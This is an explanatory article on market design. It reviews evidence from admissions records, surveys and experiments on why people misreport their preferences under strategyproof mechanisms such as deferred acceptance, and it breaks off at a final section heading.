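# Why people misreport their preferences even when honesty is their best strategy

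## What a strategyproof mechanism promises

In economics, a mechanism is a rule for allocating things that people compete for, such as school places, medical residencies, dormitory rooms or goods at auction. It takes reports from the participants, usually ranked lists or bids, and turns them into an outcome, such as who gets which school place. A mechanism is strategyproof if no participant can get a better outcome by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report.

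Over the past two decades, many school systems have switched to strategyproof mechanisms, or to close relatives of them, partly so that they could tell families to write down what they want. But in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023) reviewed the experiments and admissions data and found, across a wide variety of research methods, that substantial shares of participants write down something else. A misreport is any report that differs from the person's true preferences, whether from error, caution or intent, and the word does not imply dishonesty.

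Game theorists call a strategy dominant if it is at least as good as every alternative in every case and better in some. Under a strategyproof mechanism, honest reporting is the dominant strategy, though in many cases a false report does just as well as a true one.

### Ann, Ben and Cal

*Allocating Students to Schools*, a survey by Che, Grenet and He (2025), reports that most school systems with centralised assignment now use deferred acceptance, a procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Every student applies to the first school on her list. Each school ranks its applicants by a priority order that the authorities set in advance (siblings, distance, test scores, a lottery number). It tentatively accepts as many as it has seats for and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists. The schools compare the new applicants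 with the students they already hold and again keep those with the highest priority. Places become final only when no more students are rejected.

Take three schools, X, Y and Z, with one seat each. Ann and Ben both prefer X to Y and Y to Z. Cal prefers Y to X and X to Z. X's priority order is Cal, Ben, Ann, and Y's is Ann, Cal, Ben. (Z's order turns out not to matter.) If all three are honest, the procedure runs like this:

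1. Ann and Ben apply to X, and Cal applies to Y. X holds Ben and rejects Ann.
2. Ann applies to Y, where she has priority over Cal. Y holds Ann and rejects Cal.
3. Cal applies to X, where he has priority over Ben. X holds Cal and rejects Ben.
4. Ben applies to Y, loses to Ann, and takes the seat at Z.

Ann ends up at Y. Suppose she instead guesses that X is out of reach and puts Y first. Y holds her from the start, Cal moves on to X and displaces Ben, and Ben ends up at Z. Everyone's outcome is the same as before. A misreport is consequential if it changes the outcome the person receives, so Ann's misreport is not consequential.

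If X's order is instead Ann, Ben, Cal, an honest Ann applies to X and keeps her seat there. If she ranks the "safe" Y first, Y holds her application in round one and never rejects it, so she loses the seat at X that she would have gotten by being honest.

Ann may well not know which of these situations she is in, but she doesn't need to. Her priority at Y does not depend on when she applies there; in the first example she applied a round late and still displaced Cal. So she loses nothing by trying X. The general proof is harder, because it has to show that Ann's own application can't set off a chain of rejections that ends up hurting her. Lester Dubins and David Freedman published a proof in 1981, and Alvin Roth did so in 1982.

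Boston and many other American districts used to run a different procedure, called immediate acceptance. Each school first considers only the students who ranked it first and fills its seats from that group in priority order. Those places are final. Schools with seats left then consider the students who ranked them second, and so on down the lists. With the original priorities and honest rankings, Ben takes X, Cal takes Y, and X rejects Ann. She has the highest priority at Y, but Cal's seat there is already final, so she gets Z. If she had ranked Y first, she would have got Y.

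| Procedure | Priority order at X | Ann's school if she ranks X first (honest) | Ann's school if she ranks Y first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Cal, Ben, Ann | Y | Y |
| Deferred acceptance | Ann, Ben, Cal | X | Y |
| Immediate acceptance | Cal, Ben, Ann | Z | Y |
| Immediate acceptance | Ann, Ben, Cal | X | Y |

Under immediate acceptance, the hedge can help or hurt Ann, depending on facts she may not know. Under deferred acceptance, it can hurt her but can never help.

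### Other strategyproof rules

Serial dictatorship is the simplest strategyproof mechanism. Participants take turns in a fixed order, often drawn by lottery, and each gets the remaining option she ranked highest. Colleges assign dormitory rooms this way. Economists call the set of outcomes open to a participant, given everyone else's reports, her menu. Her own list doesn't affect her menu, so a false list can't get her a better option and may get her a worse one.

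Top trading cycles extends the idea to schools with different priority orders. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to the student with the highest priority there. This always creates at least one loop. Each student in a loop gets the school she points to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and schools. With the original priorities, Ann points to X, X to Cal, Cal to Y, and Y to Ann. Ann and Cal in effect trade priorities, so Ann gets X and Cal gets Y. Both prefer these schools to their places under deferred acceptance. Ben still gets Z and has a grievance, because he has priority over Ann at X.

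Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, whose *School Choice* (2003) brought these tools to public schools, give a short argument for why honesty is safe here. Any seat a student would have preferred to her own was already taken in an earlier loop, and she could not have broken that loop by pointing to a different school. Even so, school systems have hardly used the procedure. Che and colleagues know of only one that has, New Orleans, which dropped it after a year. They suggest that officials find it hard to explain and that parents may not tolerate seeing their priorities overridden.

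The second-price auction is also strategyproof. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth $3.50 to you and you bid $3.50. If the best rival bid is $3, you win, pay $3 and gain 50 cents. If you had bid $2.50, you would have lost the auction and missed that gain. Bidding less can't lower the price you pay, because your own bid never sets it. A bid of $7 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between $3.50 and $7, and then you pay more than the object is worth to you. If the best rival bid is $5, for example, you lose $1.50.

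*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang 2026) uses the same value but allows only whole-dollar bids, with no sale in a tie. The dominant bid is then $4. A bid of $7 leads to a different result only when the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, and it loses money in each case. Each comparison is easy, but the bidder has to think of comparing the two bids one case at a time. Obvious strategyproofness, a stricter standard, is meant to remove that need.

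### Why designers wanted it

Concern about gaming predates school choice. When American hospitals agreed on a central procedure for placing medical interns around 1951, critics of the first version saw that students might do worse by ranking a hospital highly if it was unlikely to take them. The organisers replaced it with what was in effect deferred acceptance, with hospitals applying to students, ten years before Gale and Shapley's paper. Rees-Jones and Shorrer note that this version is not strategyproof for students, although the organisers initially said it was. A redesign in the late 1990s had students apply to hospitals instead.

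Boston is the best-documented school case. Under immediate acceptance, the district's own guide told parents who wanted a better chance at their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group of about 180 members taught parents to rank either an undersubscribed school first, or a popular school first and a safe one second. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found signs of this strategizing in the application records. At the Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school, 151 families ranked the school first and only 45 ranked it second. Ranking it second was worthless because families who ranked it first had already filled it.

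In July 2005 the city's School Committee voted for deferred acceptance. Superintendent Thomas Payzant argued mainly that families could then list their true choices without hurting their chances of a place. The district could also give everyone the same short, correct advice, and parents could spend their time visiting schools instead of estimating how many siblings would apply to each.

Fairness was also a major consideration. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) modelled a city in which some families strategise and others are sincere. They proved that under immediate acceptance, the sincere families in effect lose their priority to the strategists at every school the sincere families do not rank first. This happens to Ann at Y if she is honest. In the Boston records for 2000 to 2004, nearly 20 percent of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices,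 and 27 percent of those students got none of the schools they listed. The records do not show whether some of these families gambled knowingly. The leader of the parents' group did speak against the change at a public hearing, which is consistent with the model.

The district also wanted to know which schools families preferred, because officials were debating new zone boundaries. About 80 percent of students received their stated first choice, but that figure overstated the system's success because some families had avoided stating their real one. The district complained in a memorandum that many choices were "strategic rather than reflective of actual preference".

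These aims depend on behaviour in different ways. The advice to be honest is correct whether or not anyone follows it, and a family that follows it is protected from other people's strategic reporting. But the data improve only if families report what they want. A strategyproof rule gives them no reason to misreport, but it does not ensure that they will report truthfully.

### When the list is too short

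Few real systems let applicants rank every option. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) gives current limits of twenty programmes for Chicago high schools, six schools in London and thirty choices in Beijing's college admissions. New York City allowed twelve until the 2024/2025 school year. *Longer Lists Yield Better Matchings* (2025) recounts that the city advised families to keep some of those slots for schools where they had high priority. The American residency match, which had more than 5,000 first-year programmes in 2022, charges extra for lists of more than 20 and forbids lists of more than 300.

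With such a limit, deferred acceptance is no longer strategyproof. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal can each list only two schools. If all three list their true top two, Ben is rejected by both X and Y and ends up without a school. He would do better to list Z in place of one of them. Which schools he should list now depends on his chances of getting into each. Fees or effort for each extra application have the same effect, as *Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) points out.

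Whichever schools Ben lists, he can safely rank them in their true order. *Constrained School Choice* (Haeringer and Klijn, 2008) proved that a student never does worse, and may do better, by listing the same schools in that order. If X and Z, in that order, were the only schools Ben wanted, the two-school limit would not constrain him. The ordinary result would then apply, so no other list could get him a better outcome. His real preferences rank X and Z the same way, so "Z, X" cannot get him a better outcome than "X, Z", and it could place him at Z when X would also have taken him. The result also holds for top trading cycles.

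In a laboratory test of such limits, Haeringer, Calsamiglia and Klijn (2009) found that more people departed from their true rankings, mostly by adding a safety school, which can be reasonable under a limit. A smaller share played a dominated strategy, meaning one that some alternative equals or beats in every case.

Rees-Jones and Shorrer explain that when researchers call behaviour in a real school market truthful, they often mean only that applicants ranked the schools they listed in their true order of preference. An applicant who leaves out a dream school because the form is full has not made a mistake in that sense, but one who leaves it out with slots to spare may have.

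### How anyone can tell

The researchers who studied Boston could show that families responded to incentives, but they could not count the misreports because they did not know what any family truly wanted. This problem remains under a strategyproof rule. If a student ranks school A above school B, a researcher must know that she prefers B to call that a misreport, and tastes in schools differ for many private reasons. Researchers have found ways to work around the problem, but each has its own limitations.

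Experimenters can create the preferences themselves. Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez did this in a 2006 study that became the model for later experiments. In one version, participants earned $16 for a place at the school designated as their first choice among seven imaginary schools, $13 for the second, and so on down to $2. Anyone who did not list the schools in order of payment had misreported. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) used the same method with actual parents and paid £55 for the top school. Assigning preferences lets the experimenter see every misreport and calculate exactly how much money it cost. But the setting is artificial, since participants meet an unfamiliar procedure, learn it quickly and play for small sums. The method also assumes that people care only about the money and not, for example, about the disappointment of asking for the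 top prize and being refused.

Real admissions systems sometimes include options with an obvious order of preference. In Israel, Hungary and the Australian state of Victoria, applicants could rank the same programme with and without funding as separate entries. An applicant who ranks the unfunded place above the funded one, or lists only the unfunded one, has almost certainly misreported. Looking for these choices can detect misreporting where the stakes are real, but the test covers only applicants who list such a programme, and it can't detect misrankings of two different programmes. It therefore gives little indication of how much misreporting there is overall. Researchers must also check that the scholarship carries no stigma or hidden condition that would make refusing it sensible.

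Surveys can measure ordinary preferences between schools. A researcher can ask applicants where they would go if every school would admit them and compare the answer with the list they submitted, or ask them directly whether the list reflected their true preferences. The quality of the comparison depends on the survey question. A study of high school admissions in Mexico City had no survey question about students' favourite high schools, so the researchers inferred them from the university each student hoped to attend.

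## Admissions records: applicants who turn down free money

Israel's central match for graduate study in psychology has used a version of deferred acceptance since 2014. It lists funded and unfunded places separately, so an applicant who needs the money can rank programme A with a scholarship first, programme B second and programme A without a scholarship third. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer searched the match's records for lists that ranked the unfunded version of a programme above the funded one or left the funded one out.

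Taste is a poor explanation for such lists, because the course, the teachers and the city are the same with or without the scholarship. The scholarships also had no obvious drawbacks. For master's students they were worth from about $2,000 to more than $23,000 a year, came with no conditions and had titles such as "Dean's Scholarship". The organisers kept the lists secret, set no limit on their length, and told applicants in every email and letter to submit their true preferences. A warning popped up if someone listed only one version of a programme.

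In 2014 and 2015, 672 lists included the unfunded version of a programme that also offered scholarships. Of these, 130 (19.3 percent) contained a misreport of this kind, with omissions and reversals about equally common. A dislike of long lists might explain the omissions, but it doesn't explain why 73 applicants ranked the unfunded version above the funded one. A general dislike of scholarships doesn't explain all the lists either, because 24 of the 289 that covered several such programmes ranked the funded version higher at one programme but not at another.

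### Hungary and Victoria

Hungary's central admissions system is much larger than the Israeli match, with about 100,000 applicants for bachelor's degrees each year. It scores them mainly on school grades and final exams, and each programme has separate cut-offs (the lowest score admitted) for funded and unfunded places. Funded students pay no tuition. The basic application fee covers three programmes in both versions, so adding the funded version of a programme already on the list costs nothing. Additional programmes cost extra, so the system is not fully strategyproof, but leaving out the funded version still can't help an applicant.

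Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11 percent of applicants passed up a chance at funding. In their 2018 draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, they counted 58,178 such cases among 525,275 eligible applications between 2009 and 2014. Most of these applicants left the funded version out, and only about one in eleven ranked it too low.

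To find out how many misreports were consequential, the researchers corrected one list at a time and held everyone else's outcome fixed. Because they could not know where an honest applicant would have put the missing entry, they placed it just above the unfunded version for a low estimate and at the top of the list for a high estimate. They estimated that between 12.3 and 18.7 percent of the Hungarian misreports were consequential, at an average cost of $6,600. The 2018 draft had put the average cost at $3,000 to $3,500.

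In the Australian state of Victoria, applicants could list a course at full price, about 17,000 Australian dollars a year, at a government-subsidised price, typically about 7,000, or both. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, studied the 2007 admissions round. They excluded applicants who filled all 12 slots on the form, since those applicants might have left out a course for lack of space. They counted only omissions and ignored the order of the two versions, because the admissions centre could make an applicant one offer of each kind. Of 2,915 applicants who listed a full-price course that also had a subsidised version, 1,009 left out the subsidised version at least once.

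*Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2022) compares the three systems and reports that 17 to 35 percent of applicants whose lists allow the test misreported their preferences. Its Hungarian figure covers only applicants in their last year of high school. The table adds a row from the 2018 draft for all eligible Hungarian applicants.

| System | Lists that allow the test | Lists with a misreport | Share of misreports that were consequential |
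|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2014–2015 | 672 | 130 (19%) | 2–8% |
| Hungary, high school seniors, 2009–2014 | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 4–9% |
| Hungary, all eligible applicants, 2009–2014 | 213,675 | 58,178 (27%) | 12–19% |
| Victoria, 2007 | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 1–20% |

The two Hungarian rows differ a good deal, and neither sample is ideal. The state pays for at most 12 semesters of study. Some older applicants may have used theirs up without declaring it, or may be saving them for an expensive master's degree, so the larger sample probably counts some sensible choices as misreports. Restricting the sample to high school seniors avoids that problem but leaves out many weaker applicants, who may be more prone to mistakes.

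### Who turns the money down, and when

Weaker applicants misreported more often in all three systems. In Israel, applicants whom no programme would admit were more than twice as likely to misreport as the rest. *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures* (2021), the published version of the Israeli study, also links misreporting to weaker applicants. Weak applicants may misreport because they misunderstand the procedure, or they may understand it but expect to be turned down for a scholarship anyway.

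The Australian data help to separate these explanations. Admission depended on a score based on school subjects, but students also took a general achievement test that did not affect admission. Artemov and colleagues found that students who did worse on the general test omitted more subsidised courses, which suggests that some of them misunderstood the rules. But among students with the same general test result, those with lower admission scores also omitted more. Each additional point on the admission score, which ran from 0 to 99.95, lowered the probability of an omission by about half a percentage point.

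Hungary offers stronger evidence that the odds themselves matter. In 2012 the government abruptly cut the number of funded places in business and economics from 4,900 to 250, in law from 1,300 to 300, and in social sciences from 2,100 to 1,000. By 2013 every programme that had lost its funded places offered some again, but they remained scarce. Shorrer and Sóvágó compared high school seniors' applications to these three fields in 2011 and 2013. The share with a misreport rose from 5.5 to 24.7 percent, while in the other fields it rose only from 1.8 to 2.6 percent.

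Part of that jump could come from a change in who applied. Students who can't afford tuition list only funded places, so they never make this misreport, and they may have avoided the affected fields after the cut. Applications to those fields fell from 40,684 to 26,341. Shorrer and Sóvágó calculated that even in the worst case, where every lost application would have been free of misreports, the cut would have raised the rate by 9.7 percentage points, about half of their main estimate.

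Around the same time, the government also began requiring funded students to promise to work in Hungary after graduating, for as many years as they had studied, or repay the money. That might have given some applicants a real reason to avoid funding. But the condition applied in every field, and misreports did not jump in medicine, whose graduates are especially likely to emigrate. Applicants could also accept a place with funding and then decline the money.

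A second comparison avoids both problems. Shorrer and Sóvágó compared different programmes on the same applicant's list, using lists from 2009 to 2011, before the cut and the new condition. Applicants were more likely to misreport at the programmes where funding was harder to get. A programme 10 percentiles higher in selectivity had a misreport rate about 0.4 percentage points higher, against an average of 2.2 percent. Low ability can't explain this pattern, because the analysis compares each applicant with herself. The selectivity analysis later appeared as *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism* (2024).

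### Who gains from the unclaimed money

In Hungary, poorer applicants made fewer of these misreports than richer ones, even though their families have less access to advice. Among high school seniors with similar academic records, a student one standard deviation higher on an index of family background was about 1.8 percentage points more likely to misreport; the average rate was 5.7 percent. Shorrer and Sóvágó suggest that richer applicants pay less attention to funding because they need it less.

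When a student fails to claim a waiver she could have had, it goes to someone else. The researchers traced 2,013 such cases, limited to applicants who had never attended college and had certainly lost a waiver. In 663 cases, the person who benefited would otherwise have had no college place. Many Hungarian applicants, especially poorer ones, list only funded places, so an extra waiver can decide whether they go to college. The other 1,350 beneficiaries got an option they had ranked higher, and 596 of them would otherwise have had no funding.

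The money therefore moved from better-off students to poorer ones, but the differences between the two groups were modest. Average income per person was about $6,900 in the home towns of students who lost waivers and $6,560 in those of students who gained them. About 2 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second had officially disadvantaged status. The calculation includes only the first new recipient of each waiver and assumes a fixed number of funded places in each programme.

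This pattern may not hold elsewhere. It depends on richer students caring less about the prize, which is plausible for a tuition waiver but much less plausible for a place at a sought-after school.

### How much do costless misreports matter?

Artemov and colleagues conclude that leaving out a subsidised course usually did Victorian applicants no harm. An applicant who is sure to miss a course's cut-off loses nothing by leaving it off her list. At least 80 percent of the applicants who left out a subsidised course would have received the same outcome if they had included it. Of all applicants who listed fewer than 12 courses, at most 0.72 percent lost anything through these omissions.

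The timing of the Victorian lists supports this account. Applicants submitted a first list in September, learned their scores in December and could then revise. Artemov and colleagues found more omissions in the revised lists, but fewer consequential ones. We would expect this if applicants were dropping courses they now knew they couldn't get and adding ones they now had a chance of getting.

In their 2022 paper, Artemov and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of markets where the number of colleges stays fixed while the numbers of applicants and seats grow. They call an equilibrium robust if every applicant's payoff gets arbitrarily close to her best possible payoff as the market grows. They proved that nearly all applicants may submit false lists in such an equilibrium, yet under fairly mild conditions the final assignment is almost the same as if everyone had been honest. In a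 large market no single list moves the cut-offs much, so applicants can predict which colleges they can safely omit.

The theory requires applicants to know their own scores when they apply. It doesn't cover systems such as New York City's, where many applicants can't rule out a school in advance because a lottery held after they submit their lists breaks ties between students. Hungary doesn't fit well either, because high school seniors submit their lists in February, before taking their exams in May and June. After the exams they can reorder or delete entries but not add any, so a student who left out a funded place can't add it if she does better than expected.

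Rees-Jones and Shorrer accept that most of these misreports change nothing, but stress that the losses are large when they occur. In Israel the average loss was more than $5,000, although only 3 to 10 people were affected. The Hungarian estimates cover far more people. If 12.3 to 18.7 percent of misreports cost the applicant an average of $6,600, the average cost across all misreports was roughly $800 to $1,200, with no benefit to the applicant.

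Hungarian applicants lost waivers too often to have been skipping only those they had no chance of getting. Some must have been too pessimistic or have misunderstood the rules. We can't tell from the Victorian data how common such errors were, because the number of omissions that affected the outcome could be anywhere from 14 to 201, depending on where applicants would have ranked the missing courses.

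The reassuring view is more convincing about the overall assignment than about individual applicants. Even in Hungary, only about 1.4 to 2 percent of all eligible applicants lost something through these misreports, but some applicants lost thousands of dollars that they could have had for free.

### Estimating preferences without assuming honesty

Even a harmless misreport can mislead anyone who uses the lists to learn what people want, as Boston's officials hoped to do. In the first example of deferred acceptance, Ann could not get into X, and she ended up at Y whether she ranked X or Y first. If she ranks Y first, an analyst who trusts her list will wrongly conclude that she prefers Y to X. When many students leave out schools they don't expect to get into, the most selective schools look less popular than they are. Shorrer and Sóvágó point out that the lists may also exaggerate how much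 families care about distance. Families often have priority at nearby schools, so the schools they leave out as unrealistic tend to be farther away.

Fack, Grenet and He (2015), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, proposed inferring preferences from the final assignment instead. Their method assumes that the match is stable, meaning that every student gets her favourite among the schools that would have admitted her. The analyst uses each school's cut-off to work out which schools each student could have attended, then treats her assigned school as her choice from that set. He would infer that Ann prefers Y to any other school that would have taken her, but he would infer nothing about X.

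Fack and colleagues applied the method to 1,590 students competing for places at 11 high schools in southern Paris. Statistical tests rejected the assumption that students had ranked their top choices honestly, but did not reject stability. Assuming honesty made popular and small schools look much less attractive than they were. Hassidim and colleagues note that the Paris procedure was not strategyproof, so the result is not evidence of misreporting under a strategyproof rule.

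The choice of method can greatly affect how well a school system predicts the effects of a reform. Artemov and colleagues simulated a reform with artificial applicants whose true preferences they knew. Reusing the old lists unchanged predicted the wrong assignment for 40 percent of applicants. Estimating preferences on the assumption of honesty reduced the error to 25 percent, and assuming stability reduced it to 4.5 percent. The old lists do badly because students who left out a school as hopeless may apply when a reform gives them a chance.

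Assuming stability has drawbacks too. It uses less of the information in the lists, so the estimates are less precise. The assumption is also false for every applicant who made a consequential misreport, since she did not get her favourite among the options open to her. The method therefore works well only if such misreports are rare.

### Motives and ordinary choices

Admissions records contain applicants' choices but not their reasons. Someone who leaves a scholarship off her list may be certain she won't get it, may think that asking for less improves her chances of a place, or may want to avoid the disappointment of being refused. Her list would look the same in each case. If she is avoiding disappointment, she may not be making a mistake, since that may be worth more to her than a small chance of the money.

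Stigma is an unlikely explanation in Israel, where the scholarships were prestigious and the lists secret, and in Hungary, where the stigma attaches to students who pay. It is also less plausible that Hungarian applicants wanted to leave the money for people who needed it more, because Shorrer and Sóvágó observe that poor applicants also passed up waivers, and that most of those who did so passed them up at only some of the programmes they listed. They find it harder to rule out a concern with self-image. Applicants can look up the cut-offs whatever they list, but someone who never asked for funding can more easily avoid thinking about whether she was good enough for it.

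The rates of 17 to 35 percent apply only to people who listed an unfunded or full-price option. Detected misreports make up about 4 percent of all lists studied in Victoria, 7 percent in Israel and 11 percent in Hungary. These figures exclude any misranking of two different programmes. When Hassidim and colleagues surveyed Israeli applicants after the 2015 match, about a fifth said they had ranked some programme above or below its true position, and most of these applicants had passed the scholarship test.

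## Surveys and experiments with real applicants and parents

Some researchers have supplemented the scholarship test by asking applicants about their lists. Others have given applicants and parents a paid ranking task with assigned preferences.

### What applicants say about their own lists

American medical students rank residency programmes in late February and learn the result several weeks later. In 2012, Rees-Jones surveyed students at 23 medical schools during that wait (*Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, 2016). The residency match is not quite strategyproof, because it adapts deferred acceptance to the needs of the medical market. But in simulations of five years of data, at most nine of the at least 20,000 applicants each year could have gained by misreporting their preferences.

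Rees-Jones asked the students whether they had reported "the exact ordering of your true preferences". Of the 558 who answered, 17 percent said they had not. About 5 percent said they had chosen their list strategically, and only two people said they had made a mistake. The other 11 percent gave some "other reason", often location, family or a partner. Many of them may not have misreported in the economist's sense, since a student who likes a Boston programme best but ranks Denver first because her husband works there prefers Denver overall. The 5 percent who said they were strategic are therefore better evidence of misunderstanding. Of the 27 strategic respondents who also gave a usable true order for their top four programmes, 15 had not ranked their favourite first.

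To check these answers, Rees-Jones also had the students rate what their lives would be like at each of their top four programmes. When a student rated one programme a standard deviation higher than another, she had an estimated 80 percent chance of ranking it higher if she called her list honest, but only 67 percent if she called it strategic. The gaps were smaller for ratings of happiness and life satisfaction, and could be due to chance. The answers were also stable. When 129 students took the survey again a week or two later, only five switched between calling their list honest and calling it false.

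The survey may still understate misreporting. Medical schools and the match's organisers repeatedly tell students to be honest, and some students may not want to admit that they ignored the advice. Students who volunteer for a survey may also be more conscientious than those who don't.

Researchers have also used surveys to infer misreporting without asking students to admit it. Chen and Pereyra (2019), in *Self-selection in school choice*, studied Mexico City's high schools, which admit students by serial dictatorship. They assumed that students who hoped to attend the national university, UNAM, would prefer one of its selective high schools to any other. One-fifth of these students did not rank a UNAM school first. Some of them may have preferred a school closer to home, so interpreting this figure as misreporting depends heavily on that assumption.

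Students in Mexico City submit their lists of schools before they know their priorities, so a student who leaves out a school because she thinks she can't get in may lose a place she could have had. Chen and Pereyra found that students from poorer backgrounds were especially at risk of this, whereas in Hungary richer applicants misreported more.

Tomás Larroucau and Ignacio Rios asked college applicants in Chile which programme would be their true first choice if they could get in anywhere. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that among the 90 percent of applicants who had room left on their lists, only 43 percent had ranked that programme first. This is far below the 83 percent of residency applicants who called their lists honest, but residency applicants generally rank only programmes that have already interviewed them. A Chilean applicant's favourite may be a programme she has almost no chance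 of entering, and the survey showed that applicants tended to leave such programmes off their lists.

Using later nationwide surveys, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2024) found in *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* that 40 percent of students did not apply to their preferred programme. Of these, 10 percent, or about 4 percent of all students, would have done better by including it. In a 2026 version of the paper, Larroucau and colleagues also report that many applicants lacked relevant information, so some of the omissions that hurt students may reflect wrong beliefs about their chances of admission rather than a misunderstanding of the rules.

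### Medical students and the gift cards

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested medical students' understanding instead of asking about it. In 2017, 25 medical schools forwarded an online study to their students shortly after the deadline for the real match. The researchers analysed responses from 1,714 students, about half of those contacted.

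Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for ten places at each of five imaginary programmes. A place at the best programme paid a $50 gift card, and places at the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. A student who matched nowhere got $5. The instructions said that the algorithm was the one used in the real match. They also linked to the match's own explanation, which 9 percent of students opened. Each student also received a random score on a fictional test and learned that programmes gave weight to these scores.

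The simulated applicants all ranked the programmes honestly and in the same order, so an honest student's payment depended on her position among the 50. The top ten got $50, the next ten got $25, and so on. The computer drew the rivals' ratings at random, so every student had some chance at every programme. A student in the top ten who played safe by ranking the $25 programme first would get $25 instead of $50. A student near the bottom who listed only the top three programmes would probably match nowhere, although the worst programme would certainly have taken her.

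In this task, 23.3 percent of the students misreported. Of these, 64.7 percent listed all five programmes but in the wrong order, 28.3 percent only shortened the list, and 7.0 percent shortened it and put the remaining programmes in the wrong order. Some may have been careless, though the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions and the ranking combined.

Misreporters earned $18.20 on average, and honest students earned $22.80. This gap overstates the cost of misreporting, because students with low test scores earned less whatever they did and also misreported more often. Among students in the same tenth of the score range, the average gap was about $1.70. The cost was greatest for students who could have got into the best programmes. Misreporters earned $6.11 less than honest students in the top tenth and $0.66 less in the bottom tenth.

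Because a computer assigned the scores at random, they separate the effect of poor prospects from that of poor understanding better than the admissions records could. The misreporting rate was still 28.6 percent in the second-lowest tenth of scores, compared with 14.0 percent in the second-highest. Poor prospects therefore lead to misreporting even when ability is the same.

The students also took a short version of Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 3 percentage points more likely to be honest, or 5 points once the researchers controlled for the other factors they measured.

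With the same controls, students who overestimated their reasoning test scores were 8 percentage points more likely to be honest than other students. Overconfidence usually leads to worse decisions, but Rees-Jones and Skowronek suggest that these students also overestimated their chances of getting the best programmes. If so, they asked for the $50 programme because they expected to get it, and they may have understood the algorithm no better than other students.

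Students who got advice from the match's website were more likely to be honest than those who did not, by 12 percentage points, or 10 with controls. For advice from other students, the difference was 4 points and disappeared with the controls. Some students said they had received bad advice, such as not to waste the top places on programmes that were hard to get into. The researchers did not assign advice at random, so students who used the website may have been more careful to begin with.

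The results on trust are harder to interpret. Students who trusted residency programmes to rank applicants on merit were 5 percentage points less likely to be honest, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust caused misreporting. Trust in other students made no difference. Interviewers in Denver and New Orleans met parents who thought the system was manipulating them, but 97.3 percent of the medical students trusted the match to run its algorithm honestly. Fewer than 50 students doubted this, too few for the experiment to measure the effect of such distrust precisely.

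Rees-Jones and Skowronek also tested whether people misreport because they want to rank the outcome they expect highly, perhaps to avoid disappointment. Before ranking, a randomly chosen half of the students had to name the programme where they expected to match, and the ranking page reminded them of their answer. This had no detectable effect. But the prompt only drew attention to expectations that students may already have had in mind, so it is a weak test of whether disappointment matters.

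Among students who said they had misreported to the real match, 33.0 percent misreported in the experiment, compared with 22.6 percent of those who said they had been honest. Students with shorter real lists also misreported more in the experiment. These links suggest that some of the same confusion affects both settings, but they are weak. A student who made a mistake in a ten-minute survey might have avoided it in a career decision that she had discussed with advisers for weeks. The 23.3 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many students misreport in the real match.

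In the 2012 survey, 7 percent of men and 4 percent of women said they had been strategic, but in the 2017 experiment, women were 8 percentage points more likely than men to misreport.

### Parents and students in Essex

Between July 2024 and July 2025, Freer and colleagues ran their experiment with 324 parents from the Colchester area of England and 216 students. Groups of 18 people competed for 18 seats at seven imaginary schools. The best school paid £55, and the others paid £40, £30, £20, £10, £5 and £2. Everyone had to rank all seven schools, and did so only once.

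All of the students used deferred acceptance, and half of them played for half the money. One-third of the parents also used deferred acceptance, while the others used one of two procedures that are not strategyproof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance starts with the ordinary procedure and then overrides some priorities to give people schools they ranked higher. The rank-minimising procedure ignores priorities and chooses the assignment with the lowest total rank, counting a first choice as one, a second choice as two, and so on.

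Under deferred acceptance, only 26 percent of parents ranked the schools honestly, compared with 22 percent of students (26 percent of those playing for full stakes and 18 percent of those playing for half). None of these differences was statistically significant. Parents were about as honest under the other two procedures, at 29 and 23 percent, so there is no sign that a strategyproof rule made them more honest.

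Misreporting did less harm under deferred acceptance than under the other two procedures. Under deferred acceptance, 80 of the 108 parents misreported, but only 14 of them (13 percent of all parents) changed their own outcome. All 14 did worse, by an average of 2.4 places in their true ranking. Misreports changed the outcome for 27 percent of parents under the efficiency-adjusted procedure and 47 percent under the rank-minimising one. Parents gained by misreporting only under the rank-minimising procedure, where 6 percent did. These figures come from a single set of preferences and priorities, and a different set might have made misreports more or less harmful.

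Freer and colleagues doubt that gross misunderstanding explains the low rates of honesty, because 88 percent of the parents using deferred acceptance passed a comprehension quiz within ten minutes. But the quiz did not test whether they knew that honesty was safe. Its question about deferred acceptance was whether an applicant who beats a rival in the first round is sure to keep the place. A parent can know that the place isn't guaranteed and still believe that she should not "waste" her first choice on a popular school. Of the parents who misreported, 58 percent put a school other than their favourite first.

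Parents did avoid the most obvious errors. In each group of 18, four people had high enough priority at their favourite school to be certain of a seat if they ranked it first. Under deferred acceptance, only 1 of the 24 parents in this position failed to do so, compared with 16 of the 48 students. Freer and colleagues conclude that parents misreport more deliberately than students. The samples are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The parents seem to have recognised when a seat was safe, but not that trying for an uncertain one could not hurt them.

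### Why the results differ so much

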